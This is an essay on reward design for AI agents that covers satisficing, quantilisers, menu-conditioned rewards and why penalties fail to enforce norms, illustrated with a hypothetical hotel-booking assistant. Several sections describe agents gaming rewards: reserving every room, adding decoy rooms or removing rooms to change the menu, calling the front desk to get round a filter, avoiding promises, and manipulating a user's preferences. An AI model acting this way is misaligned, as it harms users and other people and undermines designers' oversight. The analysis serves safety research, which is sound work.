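Coarse options also have a problem, which *Combinative Consequentialism and the Problem of Act Versions* traces to Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda. They noticed in the 1960s that some acts are versions of others and can have different consequences. Suppose a polite warning is better than no warning, but a warning in capital letters is worse than none. If the model would use capitals, "warn" ranks below "don't warn", even though the best response is a polite warning. The standard reply is to compare only fully specific acts, which for a language model again means whole strings.

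A very large option set causes fewer problems in this debate than it does for a menu-conditioned reward. If the aim is to find the best option, adding a thousand worse ones doesn't change the answer. But under the forceful-wording norm, adding a single option that nobody would choose can change which of the others are acceptable.

### Alternatives that a speaker left unsaid

Listeners often infer a speaker's menu of possible statements. Someone who hears that "some of the rooms are free" usually concludes that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said "all". Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how context affects meaning, explains such inferences by what the speaker could have said instead.

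Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this reasoning to reward learning. They treat human feedback as an approximately rational choice from a set of options C. The probabilities follow Luce's formula, with each option c given the strength exp(β × r(c)). Here r(c) is the expected reward of the robot behaviour that option c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. The set depends on the type of feedback:

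- For a comparison, it is the two trajectories that the person saw.
- For a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have demonstrated.
- For switching a robot off, it is switching it off or doing nothing.
- For an instruction, it is every instruction the person might have given.

Jeon and colleagues use the instruction "Do not go into the water" as an example. A robot that stands still obeys it, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said so. Suppose the user is equally likely to want the robot to stay or to walk round the water. The behaviour the user wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The instruction permits both, so its expected reward is 0.5 whichever the user wants.

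| What the user could have said | Chance that the user wants the robot to walk, with β = 5 |
|---|---|
| "Do not go into the water" | 50% |
| the same, or "Stay there" | 92% |
| the same, "Stay there" or "Walk round it" | 50% |

The third sentence cancels the inference because the user has now passed over a clear way to ask for either behaviour. Linguists call this the symmetry problem. It also affects "some of the rooms", since the speaker could have said "some but not all". A common solution is to count only alternatives no more complex than what the speaker said, which is a decision about what belongs on the menu.

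This method uses the menu to interpret the person's choice, but r is still an outcome reward, so it can't represent the forceful-wording norm.

### Assuming the wrong menu

Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can't observe an implicit set and may get it wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies the consequences. In the paper's example, a shopper notices only the more expensive of two packs of peanuts, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both packs infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

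The experiments tested five kinds of error in the option set a robot assumes, using simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best route from one set, and the robot inferred the reward from that choice while assuming a different set. Regret is how much worse the robot did than a robot that knew the real set. Each average covers 24 runs.

| Assumed set compared with the real one | Where the best route is | Mean regret |
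|---|---|---|
| smaller | in both sets | 0.04 |
| larger | in both sets | −0.04 |
| partly overlapping | in both sets | −0.001 |
| larger | only in the assumed set | 0.228 |
| partly overlapping | only in the assumed set | 2.059 |

The last kind of error did by far the most harm on average. With this error, the person's choice can be the worst route in the assumed set, in which case the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. But the median regret was zero for every kind of error, and the standard deviation for this kind was 6.38, so its high average comes from a few runs with very high regret.

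The same error could occur with text. Suppose an editor has two drafts of a warning, with forces of 4 and 5, and publishes the milder one. A learner given only the published text might wrongly include adequate drafts with forces of 2 and 3 in the editor's options and leave out the draft with a force of 5. It would then infer that the editor likes forceful wording. Recording the drafts the editor had would prevent this. Comparison data already include the alternatives, but a thumbs-up on a single response doesn't.

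Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large option set when in doubt, because this makes the worst kind of error less likely. The advice suits an outcome reward better than a menu norm. Suppose a rater who follows the forceful-wording norm sees only responses 1 and 2 and approves the first. A learner that assumes the rater saw all eight would count the approval as a violation and might conclude that the rater doesn't follow the norm.

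### Grouping responses by meaning

Sampled responses often include the same answer in different words. Xu and colleagues call such messages "virtually equivalent" and note that a set of alternatives can contain the same message twice. Repeats distort fitted rewards and can change the result of any norm that counts or averages the options.

Suppose the norm is to be no more forceful than the average adequate response. If the adequate responses have forces of 2, 3 and 4, the average is 3 and the middle one passes. If the model produces the mildest one four times and the others once each, the average falls to 2.5 and the middle one fails. Grouping the responses by meaning and counting each group once brings the average back to 3, so the middle one passes again. A common method from research on language model uncertainty is to put two responses in the same group if each implies the other.

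Grouping helps much less with the forceful-wording norm. Apart from ties, repeats don't affect which response is the most forceful or whether a milder one would be enough. Merging responses 4 and 7 changes nothing for response 1, whose chance of failing still depends on the sample size as before.

The groups must also preserve the differences that the norm is about. Six of the eight responses give the same advice, so grouping by advice would merge them into one option and leave no milder wording to compare with response 1. Grouping responses with equal scores could also merge different options. Koon objects to a similar proposal, which merges options of equal expected utility, because two options can be equally good and still be different. For example, someone could save five dogs by volunteering at a pound or by working overtime and donating the pay.

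Similar wordings can also form chains. "You could wait" is close to "I'd wait", which is close to "Please wait", which is close to "You must wait". A method that merges every pair of close neighbours puts the mildest and most forceful wordings in the same group. A stricter method must split the chain somewhere, and a designer should check that the split falls where people hear a difference in force.

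### What a usable definition must fix

Before a menu-conditioned reward can give a stable verdict on a response, the designer has to settle several questions:

- Which responses belong on the menu? This includes deciding what makes a response good enough, and whether to count responses that the model could write but a filter would block.
- Which differences make two responses separate options, and how does the norm treat ties?
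- How does the system produce the menu? If it uses samples, their number and the sampling settings should be the same in training and testing.
- Who sees the menu? Raters and the reward model need the same one, and the model that writes the response needs enough information to tell which menu it faces.

For the forceful-wording norm, a designer could define four levels of force: suggesting, recommending, instructing and commanding. The menu would contain every level at which an adequate response to the prompt exists. Paraphrases at the same level would count once, and the menu wouldn't depend on which responses the developer sampled. If a fire alarm is ringing and only a command would be adequate, the model may give one.

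Response 1 is an instruction. A command to wait for approval would also be adequate and is more forceful, so response 1 isn't at the most forceful level on the menu and passes, regardless of the sample. A designer who thinks it should fail because a recommendation would have been enough is applying a different norm, "use no more force than necessary". That norm depends only on how much force the prompt calls for and how much the response uses, so an ordinary reward on the prompt and the response can express it without a menu.

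## Satisficing written as maximisation

The forceful-wording norm depended on whether a milder response "would do". An agent that applies only this standard, taking any option that is good enough, is satisficing. The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea in the 1950s because he doubted that people have the information or computing power to find the best option. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) quotes Simon's definition, under which a satisficer chooses an option that meets certain criteria but may not be the only one that does, or the best. If the criterion is a minimum value, that minimum is called the aspiration level.

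### Fixed and varying aspiration levels

Suppose the small, medium and large rooms are worth 1, 2 and 3 as before, and the user's aspiration level is 2. A designer can write this as a threshold reward of 1 for any room worth at least 2 and 0 for any other. The medium and large rooms both earn 1, so an assistant that maximises the reward may book either.

The small room and a dormitory bed worth nothing to the user both score 0, so if these are the only two options, the assistant may book the bed. Capping each option's value at the level, instead of scoring it 1 or 0, fixes this. The bed then scores 0, the small room 1, and the medium and large rooms 2 each.

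Both versions are outcome rewards, so they satisfy contraction consistency and a condition called strong expansion. Strong expansion requires that if a menu grows and at least one of the old options is acceptable on the new menu, every option that was acceptable before is still acceptable. When a choice function may accept several options from a finite menu, an outcome reward can represent it if and only if it satisfies both conditions.

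Tyson generalises this by letting the level depend on the menu. Option x is acceptable on menu M if v(x) ≥ θ(M), where θ(M) is never higher than the best value on M. The corresponding menu-conditioned reward r(x, M) is 1 if x is acceptable on M and 0 if it isn't. If θ(M) equals the best value on M for every menu M, the result is ordinary maximisation. The table applies part of one of Tyson's examples to the rooms.

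| Menu | Level | Acceptable options |
|---|---|---|
| bed, small, medium, large | 1 | small, medium, large |
| bed, small, medium | 1 | small, medium |
| small, medium, large | 3 | large |
| small, medium | 1 | small, medium |

The small room is acceptable on the first menu but not on the third, which is the same except that it lacks the bed, so these choices violate contraction consistency. Tyson explains this by supposing that the person always prefers the large room but may not notice this preference on a longer menu. He assumes that anyone who notices a preference on a long menu also notices it on every shorter menu that contains both options. The choices still satisfy strong expansion.

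Option x defeats option y if, on some menu containing both, x is acceptable and y isn't. Tyson proves that, for finite sets of options, fixed values with a menu-dependent level can represent a choice function if and only if no chain of defeats leads back to the option it started from. Tyson also proves that if the choices also satisfy strong expansion, the levels can be set so that whenever menu A is part of menu B, either nothing on A reaches B's level or A's level is at least as high as B's.

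The room norm fails the first test because it selects small over medium from {small, medium}, but medium over small when all three rooms are free. It fails however the designer values the rooms, because the option with the highest value always reaches the level. If only one option is acceptable on each menu, it must therefore be the one with the highest value, and the rule is ordinary maximisation. Tyson remarks that Baigent and Gaertner's polite chooser somewhat resembles a satisficer, but a minimum standard can't explain turning down the largest room for being the largest.

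The level can also depend on past results. Suppose the level for each trip is the value of the room booked on the previous one, starting at 2. The medium and large rooms are free on the first trip, and the small and medium rooms on the second. If the assistant books the large room first, it earns 1 and then 0, because no free room on the second trip is worth 3. If it books the medium room twice, it earns 1 each time. An assistant that maximises its total reward therefore avoids the large room, because booking it would raise the level for the second trip. Maximising the reward for each trip separately would remove this incentive.

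### Best options and options that nothing beats

Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* distinguishes a best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which is not worse than any other. The two can differ when a person can't rank some of the options. If a user can't rank a small, quiet room against a large, noisy one, both are maximal, but neither is best because neither is at least as good as the other.

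Like the DReST agents, this user isn't indifferent. Free breakfast would improve the small room but might not settle the choice. Giving unranked rooms equal numbers therefore fails, because the small room would then get the same number with and without breakfast.

Sen counts choosing a maximal option as maximising, so some satisficers are maximisers in his sense. If the user ranks every acceptable room above every unacceptable one and makes no other comparisons, each acceptable room is maximal whenever it is available. The threshold reward picks out the same rooms but represents them as equally good, which the user never judged them to be.

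If a user does rank the large room above the medium one and both are free, the medium room isn't maximal in that user's own ranking. Accepting it counts as maximising only if we leave out differences above the satisficing level, either because the user doesn't notice them, as in Tyson's account, or because the user has decided to ignore them.

### What the threshold reward leaves open

A threshold reward doesn't determine which acceptable option the agent takes. Tyson considers this an advantage of his theory, because it leaves room for influences such as advertising and the way a shop displays its goods. The booking assistant's choice may depend on the order in which the hotel's website lists the rooms. If the assistant takes the first room that reaches the level, it books the medium or the large room, whichever is listed first, and earns 1 either way.

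The reward also doesn't tell the agent when to stop looking. Once the assistant has found a medium room, it earns 1 whether it books immediately or first checks every hotel in the city. Adding a cost for each search would give it a reason to stop, but a designer who knows the costs can often derive the aspiration level from ordinary maximisation. Suppose each search turns up a room worth 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, costs 0.4, and leaves earlier rooms available:

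- With a small room in hand, another search gains 1 on average, so it is worth the cost.
- With a medium room in hand, another search gains 1/3 on average, so the assistant should stop.

The best policy is to accept any room worth at least 2. If searching cost only 0.2, the assistant should hold out for the large room. In this example, satisficing is just a good search policy for a maximiser. But the calculation requires the probabilities and costs, and Simon thought that people often lack this information or can't use it.

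### A modest plan and an extreme one

A threshold reward gives an AI system no reason to seek a result that is better than good enough, but it still gives the system a reason to seek more certainty that the result is good enough. Satisficing may therefore not stop the system from going to extremes, though it seems like a natural way to do so.

Suppose the user needs a room worth at least 2. The modest plan is to reserve one medium room, which works with probability 0.95 because hotels sometimes overbook. The extreme plan is to reserve every medium room in town until the user arrives, which works with probability 0.999 and leaves other travellers without rooms. The expected threshold reward of a plan is its probability of reaching the level:

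- modest plan: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95
- extreme plan: 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.999

An assistant that maximises this reward picks the extreme plan. If both plans were certain to work, both would earn a reward of 1, so the problem arises only under uncertainty, which real plans nearly always involve. Lowering the aspiration level helps only if it makes the modest plan as reliable as the extreme one. A penalty of more than 0.049 for taking other travellers' rooms would reverse the choice, but the designer would have to foresee this particular harm.

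The assistant could instead apply satisficing to the plans themselves and accept any plan that works with probability at least 0.9. It would then no longer have to choose the extreme plan, but it still could, because that plan also passes. The choice would depend on how the assistant picks from the acceptable plans.

This rule is no longer equivalent to a reward on outcomes. Suppose plan A always works and plan B works with probability 0.8. Choosing between them with a fair coin works with probability 0.9, so the rule accepts A and the coin toss but rejects B. Under any reward on outcomes or histories, the coin toss has an expected reward halfway between those of A and B, so if A is better than B, it is also better than the coin toss. The rule instead treats A and the coin toss as equally acceptable, which violates the independence axiom that Bowling and colleagues use.

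The assistant also has to estimate each plan's chance of working. Suppose it is 85 per cent sure that the modest plan meets the 0.9 standard and 99 per cent sure that the extreme plan does. If it maximises the chance of passing, it picks the extreme plan again. To avoid this, it also has to accept a good enough chance of passing.

The assistant's choice now depends heavily on the order in which it considers plans. If it starts with the most reliable plan and stops at the first one that passes, it always picks the extreme plan. Suppose instead it draws plans at random from the way people usually book rooms. Of those bookings, 60 per cent are careless and work with probability 0.7, 39.99 per cent follow the modest plan, and 0.01 per cent follow the extreme plan. An assistant that keeps drawing until a plan passes picks the extreme plan with probability 0.0001/0.4, or once in 4,000 bookings.

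### Quantilisers

An agent that searches in this way is a quantiliser. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents this design by its researcher Jessica Taylor as a safer alternative to maximising expected utility. Its example is a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. *when to use quantilization* defines a q-quantiliser as an agent that ranks actions by expected utility and returns a random action from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which could describe what people normally do. Drawing until a plan passes the 0.9 standard gives a quantiliser with q = 0.4, because 40 per cent of the usual bookings pass.

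| How the assistant picks a plan | Chance of the extreme plan | Chance that the booking works |
|---|---|---|
| as people usually do | 0.01% | 80.0% |
| quantiliser, q = 0.4 | 0.025% | 95.0% |
| quantiliser, q = 0.01 | 1% | 95.0% |
| quantiliser, q = 0.0001 | 100% | 99.9% |

The first step removes the careless plans and raises the success rate by 15 percentage points at almost no risk. Reducing q from 0.4 to 0.01 makes the extreme plan 40 times as likely but barely improves the success rate.

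A quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. For example, if the extreme plan does 1,000 units of harm and the other plans do none, people's usual bookings cause 0.1 units on average, and a quantiliser with q = 0.4 causes at most 0.25 on average.

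This guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* argues that a teacher may leave some possible failures out of the reward, but not mistakes the teacher often makes. If 5 per cent of people reserved every room in town, a quantiliser with q = 0.05 would do so every time. The bound also weakens when an agent quantilises each of several decisions separately. With q = 0.4, ten separate decisions could make a harmful sequence up to 2.5¹⁰ (about 9,500) times as likely, whereas quantilising whole plans keeps the factor at 2.5.

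A reward on outcomes can't represent a quantiliser by itself, because it never makes randomising strictly better than every fixed choice. With q = 0.01, any reward that made the 99-to-1 mixture of the modest and extreme plans optimal would also make always following the extreme plan optimal. DReST avoids this problem, but it needs more information than the outcome of one booking. The simplest description of a quantiliser keeps the original utility and limits how likely each action may be. Setting that limit requires the base distribution and q.

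In a discussion in its newsletter, Forethought contrasts quantilisers with risk-averse AIs, for which each additional gain is worth less than the last. This kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximising expected utility, so a reward can represent it. But it wouldn't change the choice between the two booking plans, because both aim at the same result and the extreme one is more likely to achieve it. Forethought also says that how to train a quantiliser is an open problem.

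### Agents that aim for a range

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) design agents that don't maximise their main goal. The user chooses several quantities that add up over an episode and specifies a set of acceptable values for their expected totals. In one of their examples, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The set must be convex, which means any average of two acceptable points is also acceptable.

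The agent starts by working out which totals it can achieve. After each step, it updates its aspiration to fit the situation it has reached. Suppose the only quantity is the value of a hotel room, and the agent is about to learn which of two equally likely hotels has space. The first offers rooms worth between 1 and 3, and the second between 0 and 2, so the average it can achieve runs from 0.5 to 2.5. If the agent aspires to an average of 1.5, the midpoint of this range, it aims for the midpoint at whichever hotel it gets, which is 2 at the first and 1 at the second. These two values average to 1.5.

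Dima and colleagues prove that their algorithm fulfils every achievable aspiration in a finite environment where no state can recur, if the agent knows the transition probabilities. The computation grows only linearly with the number of possible transitions. An agent with a goal of "at least this much" starts as a satisficer. But as it updates its aspiration, the aspiration's upper limit can fall below the highest total still achievable, and the agent then avoids maximising in more situations than a satisficer would.

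An upper limit on the expected total doesn't rule out extreme plans. Suppose the aspiration is a success rate between 0.90 and 0.96. The extreme plan, which takes every room in town, succeeds with probability 0.999, which is too high. But an agent that follows this plan 95 per cent of the time and does nothing otherwise succeeds with probability 0.949, which is within the range.

Dima and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with such harms. The first, for harms the designer can name, is to add a limit on their probability to the aspiration. Requiring a success rate of at least 0.9 and at most a 1 per cent chance of leaving other travellers without rooms would restrict the extreme plan to 1 per cent of bookings.

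To guard against harms that nobody has named, the agent can favour cautious actions among those that meet its aspiration. One criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, perhaps learned from people. Another, called disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make its environment. Dima and colleagues advise against optimising these criteria fully, because that could bring back the problems of maximisation. They propose choosing actions at random, with higher probabilities for those that score better. Their main numerical experiments measured how much computation the method needs, so they don't show whether these criteria prevent harm.

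### Satisficing methods for language models

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) sets aspiration levels for some criteria and maximises another. Its method, SITAlign, could make a language model's responses as helpful as possible while keeping them harmless enough. To find a level for harmlessness, the researchers generated responses with a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with a reward model and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. The scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90 per cent of responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless.

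SITAlign adjusts the model's output during generation, without retraining. For each token, it takes ten candidates, estimates the final scores each is likely to lead to, and raises the probability of those with better estimates. The weight on harmlessness is meant to be zero if the response is already on course to meet the level, and positive otherwise.

The researchers compared SITAlign with MOD, which maximises a weighted sum of the criteria. They scored each method by how often GPT-4 judged its responses at least as good as a baseline's. SITAlign beat MOD by 22.3 per cent on helpfulness while still meeting the harmlessness level. When the second criterion was humour, its margin on helpfulness was about 10 per cent. MOD did better on the second criterion, as one would expect, since any improvement there raises the weighted sum. Raising SITAlign's harmlessness level made its responses less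 helpful, and beyond a certain point no longer made them noticeably more harmless.

These results show that giving up unnecessary gains on one criterion can improve another. They don't resolve the objection about extreme plans, because SITAlign still maximises helpfulness. The harmlessness level also applies to an average. If half the possible responses scored 0 and half scored −24, the average would be −12 and the constraint would hold, even though half the responses would be well below it. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation, where a model earns high scores from a reward model without improving.

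Over-optimisation also affects best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that a large N can select responses very unlike the model's typical ones, on which the reward model is less accurate. The selected responses may be poor by the standard the reward model was meant to measure. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it is in a single sample, so N acts much like 1/q in a quantiliser. Taking the first response above a fixed score would give a quantiliser exactly, with the model as the base distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* keeps the maximisation but subtracts a penalty from the scores of responses that the reward model is uncertain about.

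*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to a threshold reward. Many popular reward models react to unimportant differences between responses, so the paper groups scores into classes to make small differences no longer count. It reports that this leads to better policies, though all its results come from one 8-billion-parameter model.

The paper also warns that discretising can slow learning, and the GRPO formula suggests one reason. If four responses score 9, 6, 5 and 2, a cut at 5.5 gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If all four score above the cut, they get equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group. Training with two classes still favours a policy that reaches the upper class 99.9 per cent of the time over one that reaches it 95 per cent of the time, whatever the first policy does to get there.

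## How a conditioned reward can fail to hold a norm

A reward can produce the right booking on every menu its designer tested and still give the assistant a reason to break or evade the norm elsewhere. The room reward used so far, which subtracts 2.5 from the value of the largest of several rooms, can fail this way when a very valuable room is available or when the assistant can influence the list of rooms. A penalty for broken promises has a similar weakness, because the assistant can avoid it by never promising anything.

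### A room worth more than the penalty

Suppose the hotel also rents out a hall worth 6 to the user. On a menu of medium, large and hall, the rewards are 2, 3 and 6 − 2.5 = 3.5, so the assistant books the hall, although the norm calls for the large room. The hall is worth 3 more than the large room, so the gap in value is larger than the penalty, as it was with {small, suite}.

In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue that any reward can teach an agent a norm only as a penalty to weigh against whatever it gains by breaking the norm. The reward can't remove a type of action from the options the agent considers. The agent will therefore break the norm if the gain is large enough, even when the penalty is certain.

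Baum and colleagues give the example of an email agent that negotiates a deal and must not disclose the private content of the messages it handles. For someone who accepts this norm, closing the deal is no reason at all to disclose a message. The norm isn't absolute, since forwarding a message that reveals a threat to someone's safety may be right, but another norm justifies that exception, not the deal. A reward that only penalizes disclosure loses this distinction, because it puts the deal and the breach of confidence on the same scale. Baum and colleagues say the same of Safe RLHF, a training method that states harmlessness as a separate constraint, because it enforces the constraint through a penalty whose multiplier rises or falls until the constraint holds on average.

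They think a penalty is enough for some norms. Society accepts that a driver in a hurry may occasionally speed and pay the fine. Their argument is about norms that no gain to the agent's task should override, which typically protect particular people from being used for someone else's ends. The room norm is probably closer to the speed limit. If the user badly needed the hall, many people would forgive the booking, as they might forgive the guest who took the only mango. Keeping a promise to a colleague is more like keeping a confidence, since she may have made plans that depend on it.

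The argument is about what a reward encodes, and Baum and colleagues allow that something like a constraint might still emerge inside a trained network. But if an assistant simply books the room with the highest reward, the reward directly determines its behaviour.

### Constraints restated as preferences

Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* treats some norms as constraints that people impose on themselves. The chooser first narrows the menu to the options she considers permissible, then picks a maximal one from those. Bossert and Suzumura's list of forbidden pairs works the same way, and they require every menu to have at least one permitted option.

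Whether the assistant treats the norm as a constraint or a penalty affects what an observer can learn from its choices. Suppose it books the medium room when all three are available. If the norm is a constraint, the booking shows that the user likes medium at least as much as small, but it doesn't show how the user compares medium with large. If the norm is a penalty of 2.5, the booking also shows that the large room is worth at most 2.5 more to the user than the medium one.

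Sen noted that a constraint can be restated as an "as if" preference that produces the same choices. On each menu, we rank every permitted option above every forbidden one and otherwise keep the original ranking. If the norm forbids the same options on every menu, one ranking works for all of them. For example, a rule against smoking rooms can be restated as a ranking that puts all non-smoking rooms on top, provided every menu includes a non-smoking room. The room norm forbids the medium room on {small, medium} but permits it when all three rooms are free, so its "as if" preference has to change with the menu.

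This suggests a way to make the room norm hold however valuable the largest room is. Instead of subtracting a fixed 2.5, a designer could set the reward for the largest of several rooms to 1 less than the value of the least valuable room on the menu. With medium, large and hall available, the reward for the hall would be 2 − 1 = 1, even if the hall were worth a million.

The protection covers only a single booking, though. Suppose the hall comes with a voucher that adds 4 to the reward for the next trip. Booking the hall then earns 1 + 4 = 5, and the large room earns 3, so the assistant books the hall. When an agent adds up rewards over time, a large enough later gain can outweigh any finite penalty for a violation. Baum and colleagues' argument on this point holds even for rewards that take the menu into account.

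### A penalty larger than any possible gain

The simplest reply to the argument is to raise the penalty. If no room is worth more than 6 or less than 1, any penalty above 5 prevents the assistant from deliberately booking the largest room.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a systematic version of this, called ethical embedding. The designer writes one reward for the task and another for the norm, then looks for the smallest weight on the norm that makes every optimal policy for the combined reward also optimal for the norm. An agent that learns the combined reward well enough is guaranteed to follow the norm as well as the environment allows.

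The guarantee applies only to the environment used to calculate the weight. If the hotel later opens a ballroom worth 20, the ballroom still has a reward of 14.9 after a penalty of 5.1. Baum and colleagues similarly object that agents in use can face gains larger than any penalty they learned in training.

The penalty must also be larger when an action only risks a violation. Suppose one way of booking improves the expected value of the room by 0.1 but has a 1 per cent chance of giving the user the largest room. To deter the assistant, the penalty must be more than 0.1/0.01 = 10, although 5.1 was enough to deter every deliberate violation. If gains can be arbitrarily large or risks arbitrarily small, no finite penalty is always enough.

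### Putting the norm first

Another reply is to give the norm strict priority. Each option gets two scores, one for compliance and one for value, and the assistant uses value only to break ties in compliance. The large room scores (0, 3) and the hall scores (−1, 6), so the assistant chooses the large room, however much the hall is worth. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) similarly defines a policy as ethical if it is optimal for a separate compliance reward, and as ethical-optimal if it also does best at the task among the ethical policies.

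Once outcomes are uncertain, no single number can replace the two scores, because strict priority violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The assistant prefers the large room to the medium one, and the medium one to the forbidden hall. Continuity requires some gamble between the large room and the hall to be exactly as good as the medium room. But under strict priority, any gamble that might lead to the hall is worse than the medium room, however small the chance.

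*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which preferences require an ordered list of utilities rather than a single reward. It also shows that an agent with such preferences still has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows more broadly that a single Markov reward can express almost none of the tasks that combine several objectives.

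Baum and colleagues accept that strict priority prevents outbidding but object that it ranks considerations in the same order in every context. Suppose a user needs wheelchair access and only the largest room has it. An assistant that puts the room norm first would book a room the user can't enter. A third score for accessibility, ranked above the norm, would fix this case. But no fixed order works for two considerations if each should take priority over the other in different circumstances.

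Strict priority also makes the assistant extremely cautious. Suppose the list shows all three rooms, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone has just taken the large one, which would make the medium room the largest. With a penalty of 2.5, that chance lowers the expected reward for the medium room by 0.0025, and the assistant still books it. With strict priority, the assistant books the small room to avoid the risk.

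Baum and colleagues point out that practical methods often allow some tolerance. If the assistant ignored any risk of a violation below 1 per cent, it would book the medium room again. But it would also accept a 0.9 per cent chance of breaking the norm for even a slightly better room.

### Rewarding only compliance, or removing the option

The designer could reward only compliance, giving 1 for any booking that follows the norm and 0 for any other. The hall's value would then give the assistant no reason to book it. But when all three rooms are free, the small and medium rooms both earn 1, so the assistant has no reason to pick the better one. An assistant that maximised total compliance would also break the norm once today if that prevented two violations tomorrow.

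For norms that no gain should override, Baum and colleagues want the forbidden action to be unavailable. In the hotel example, software could delete the largest of several rooms from the list before the assistant sees it. The assistant would then apply an ordinary outcome reward to the remaining rooms. If the list contained medium, large and hall, the assistant would see only medium and large, and would book the large room. This implements Sen's constraint in software by putting the norm in the filter instead of the reward.

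The filter can also allow exceptions. Baum and colleagues suggest that the email agent could handle ordinary correspondence itself, while messages to anyone outside an approved list pass through a gate. A person would then decide on exceptions, such as forwarding the threat.

Removing the option works best when the forbidden action requires something the software controls, such as permission to open a file. Blocking a secret that the agent paraphrases in a message to an approved recipient is much harder, and Baum and colleagues concede that this action can be made only approximately unavailable. Likewise, a filter on the hotel's list wouldn't stop an assistant with phone access from calling the front desk and asking for the hall.

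### Paying to change the menu

Even if the filter works perfectly, the assistant still has a reason to change the list of rooms. The table shows the reward the assistant receives on each menu under the original reward, with the penalty of 2.5, and the figures are the same with the filter.

| Menu | Room the assistant books | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| small | small | 1 |
| medium | medium | 2 |
| large | large | 3 |
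| small, medium | small | 1 |
| small, large | small | 1 |
| medium, large | medium | 2 |
| small, medium, large | medium | 2 |

When the list is {small, medium}, the assistant earns a reward of 1. If it can get the large room added, it earns 2 by booking the medium room. It would therefore give up as much as 1 unit of reward to add a room it does not intend to book.

The assistant can gain even more by removing a room. On {small, large}, it books the small room and earns 1. Without the small room, only the large room is left, so the norm no longer applies and the assistant earns 3. It would accept a loss of up to 2 in reward to remove the small room, perhaps by reserving it under another name.

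An outcome reward doesn't create these incentives, because removing an option can never improve the best result available, and adding one improves it only if the agent takes the new option.

Changing the menu is sometimes acceptable. If the assistant persuades the hotel to release a large room it was holding back, and another traveller books it, both guests benefit. But the assistant gets the same reward if the added room is so expensive that nobody will ever book it, which only makes the assistant's own booking look modest.

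One remedy is to subtract the highest reward on each menu from all the rewards on that menu. This doesn't change which booking the assistant makes from a given menu. The best booking then has a reward of 0 on every menu, so the assistant gains nothing by changing the menu. But it also gains nothing by finding a hotel with better rooms, which is part of its job.

Another remedy is to score each booking against the list as it stood before the assistant acted. If the original list was {small, medium}, booking the medium room still earns −0.5 after the assistant adds the large room. However, this method also ignores changes that should count. If another guest cancels and frees the large room, booking the medium one no longer breaks the norm. To allow for this, the reward has to distinguish changes the assistant caused from changes it didn't.

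### Rewards that the agent can influence

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar incentive when the AI can change the preferences of the person who evaluates it. In its model, the reward function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences, and the AI's actions can alter that state.

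In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates it at 100. If each step counts according to Bob's preferences at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Whenever there are more than two steps, the optimal policy is to show him conspiracy theories throughout. The booking assistant has the same kind of incentive to accept a loss now so that a later action is judged by a more favourable standard.

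Judging every step by Bob's initial preferences removes the incentive to make him believe in conspiracies. But if he already believes in them when training starts, the policy that earns the most reward is to keep showing them to him, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Scoring bookings against the original list of rooms has a similar drawback, because that standard may be out of date.

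Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for handling changing preferences. Each either allows influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only optimal behaviour. Limiting how far ahead the AI plans can help, but not reliably. A booking assistant that considered only the reward for its next action wouldn't pay to have a room added first, but it also wouldn't spend time searching for a better hotel.

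Including Bob's cognitive state in the environment state doesn't solve the problem either, because someone still has to decide which of his preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues also note that the same mathematical model can describe a case where the influence seems welcome. Likewise, one model can describe the added hotel room whether it helps another traveller or is only a decoy.

### Avoiding the situations where a norm applies

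A penalty of 2.5 for breaking a promise to leave the medium room free gives the assistant no reason to make that promise. As in the earlier promise example, it earns 2 by declining and only 1 by promising and keeping its word. It therefore never promises, so it never breaks the norm, but its colleagues can't make arrangements that depend on it.

Strict priority makes this worse. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a mix-up will force the assistant to break its promise. With the penalty, this risk lowers the expected reward of promising by 0.025, which a modest benefit from promising could outweigh. With strict priority, declining to promise is always better, because it carries no risk of a broken promise.

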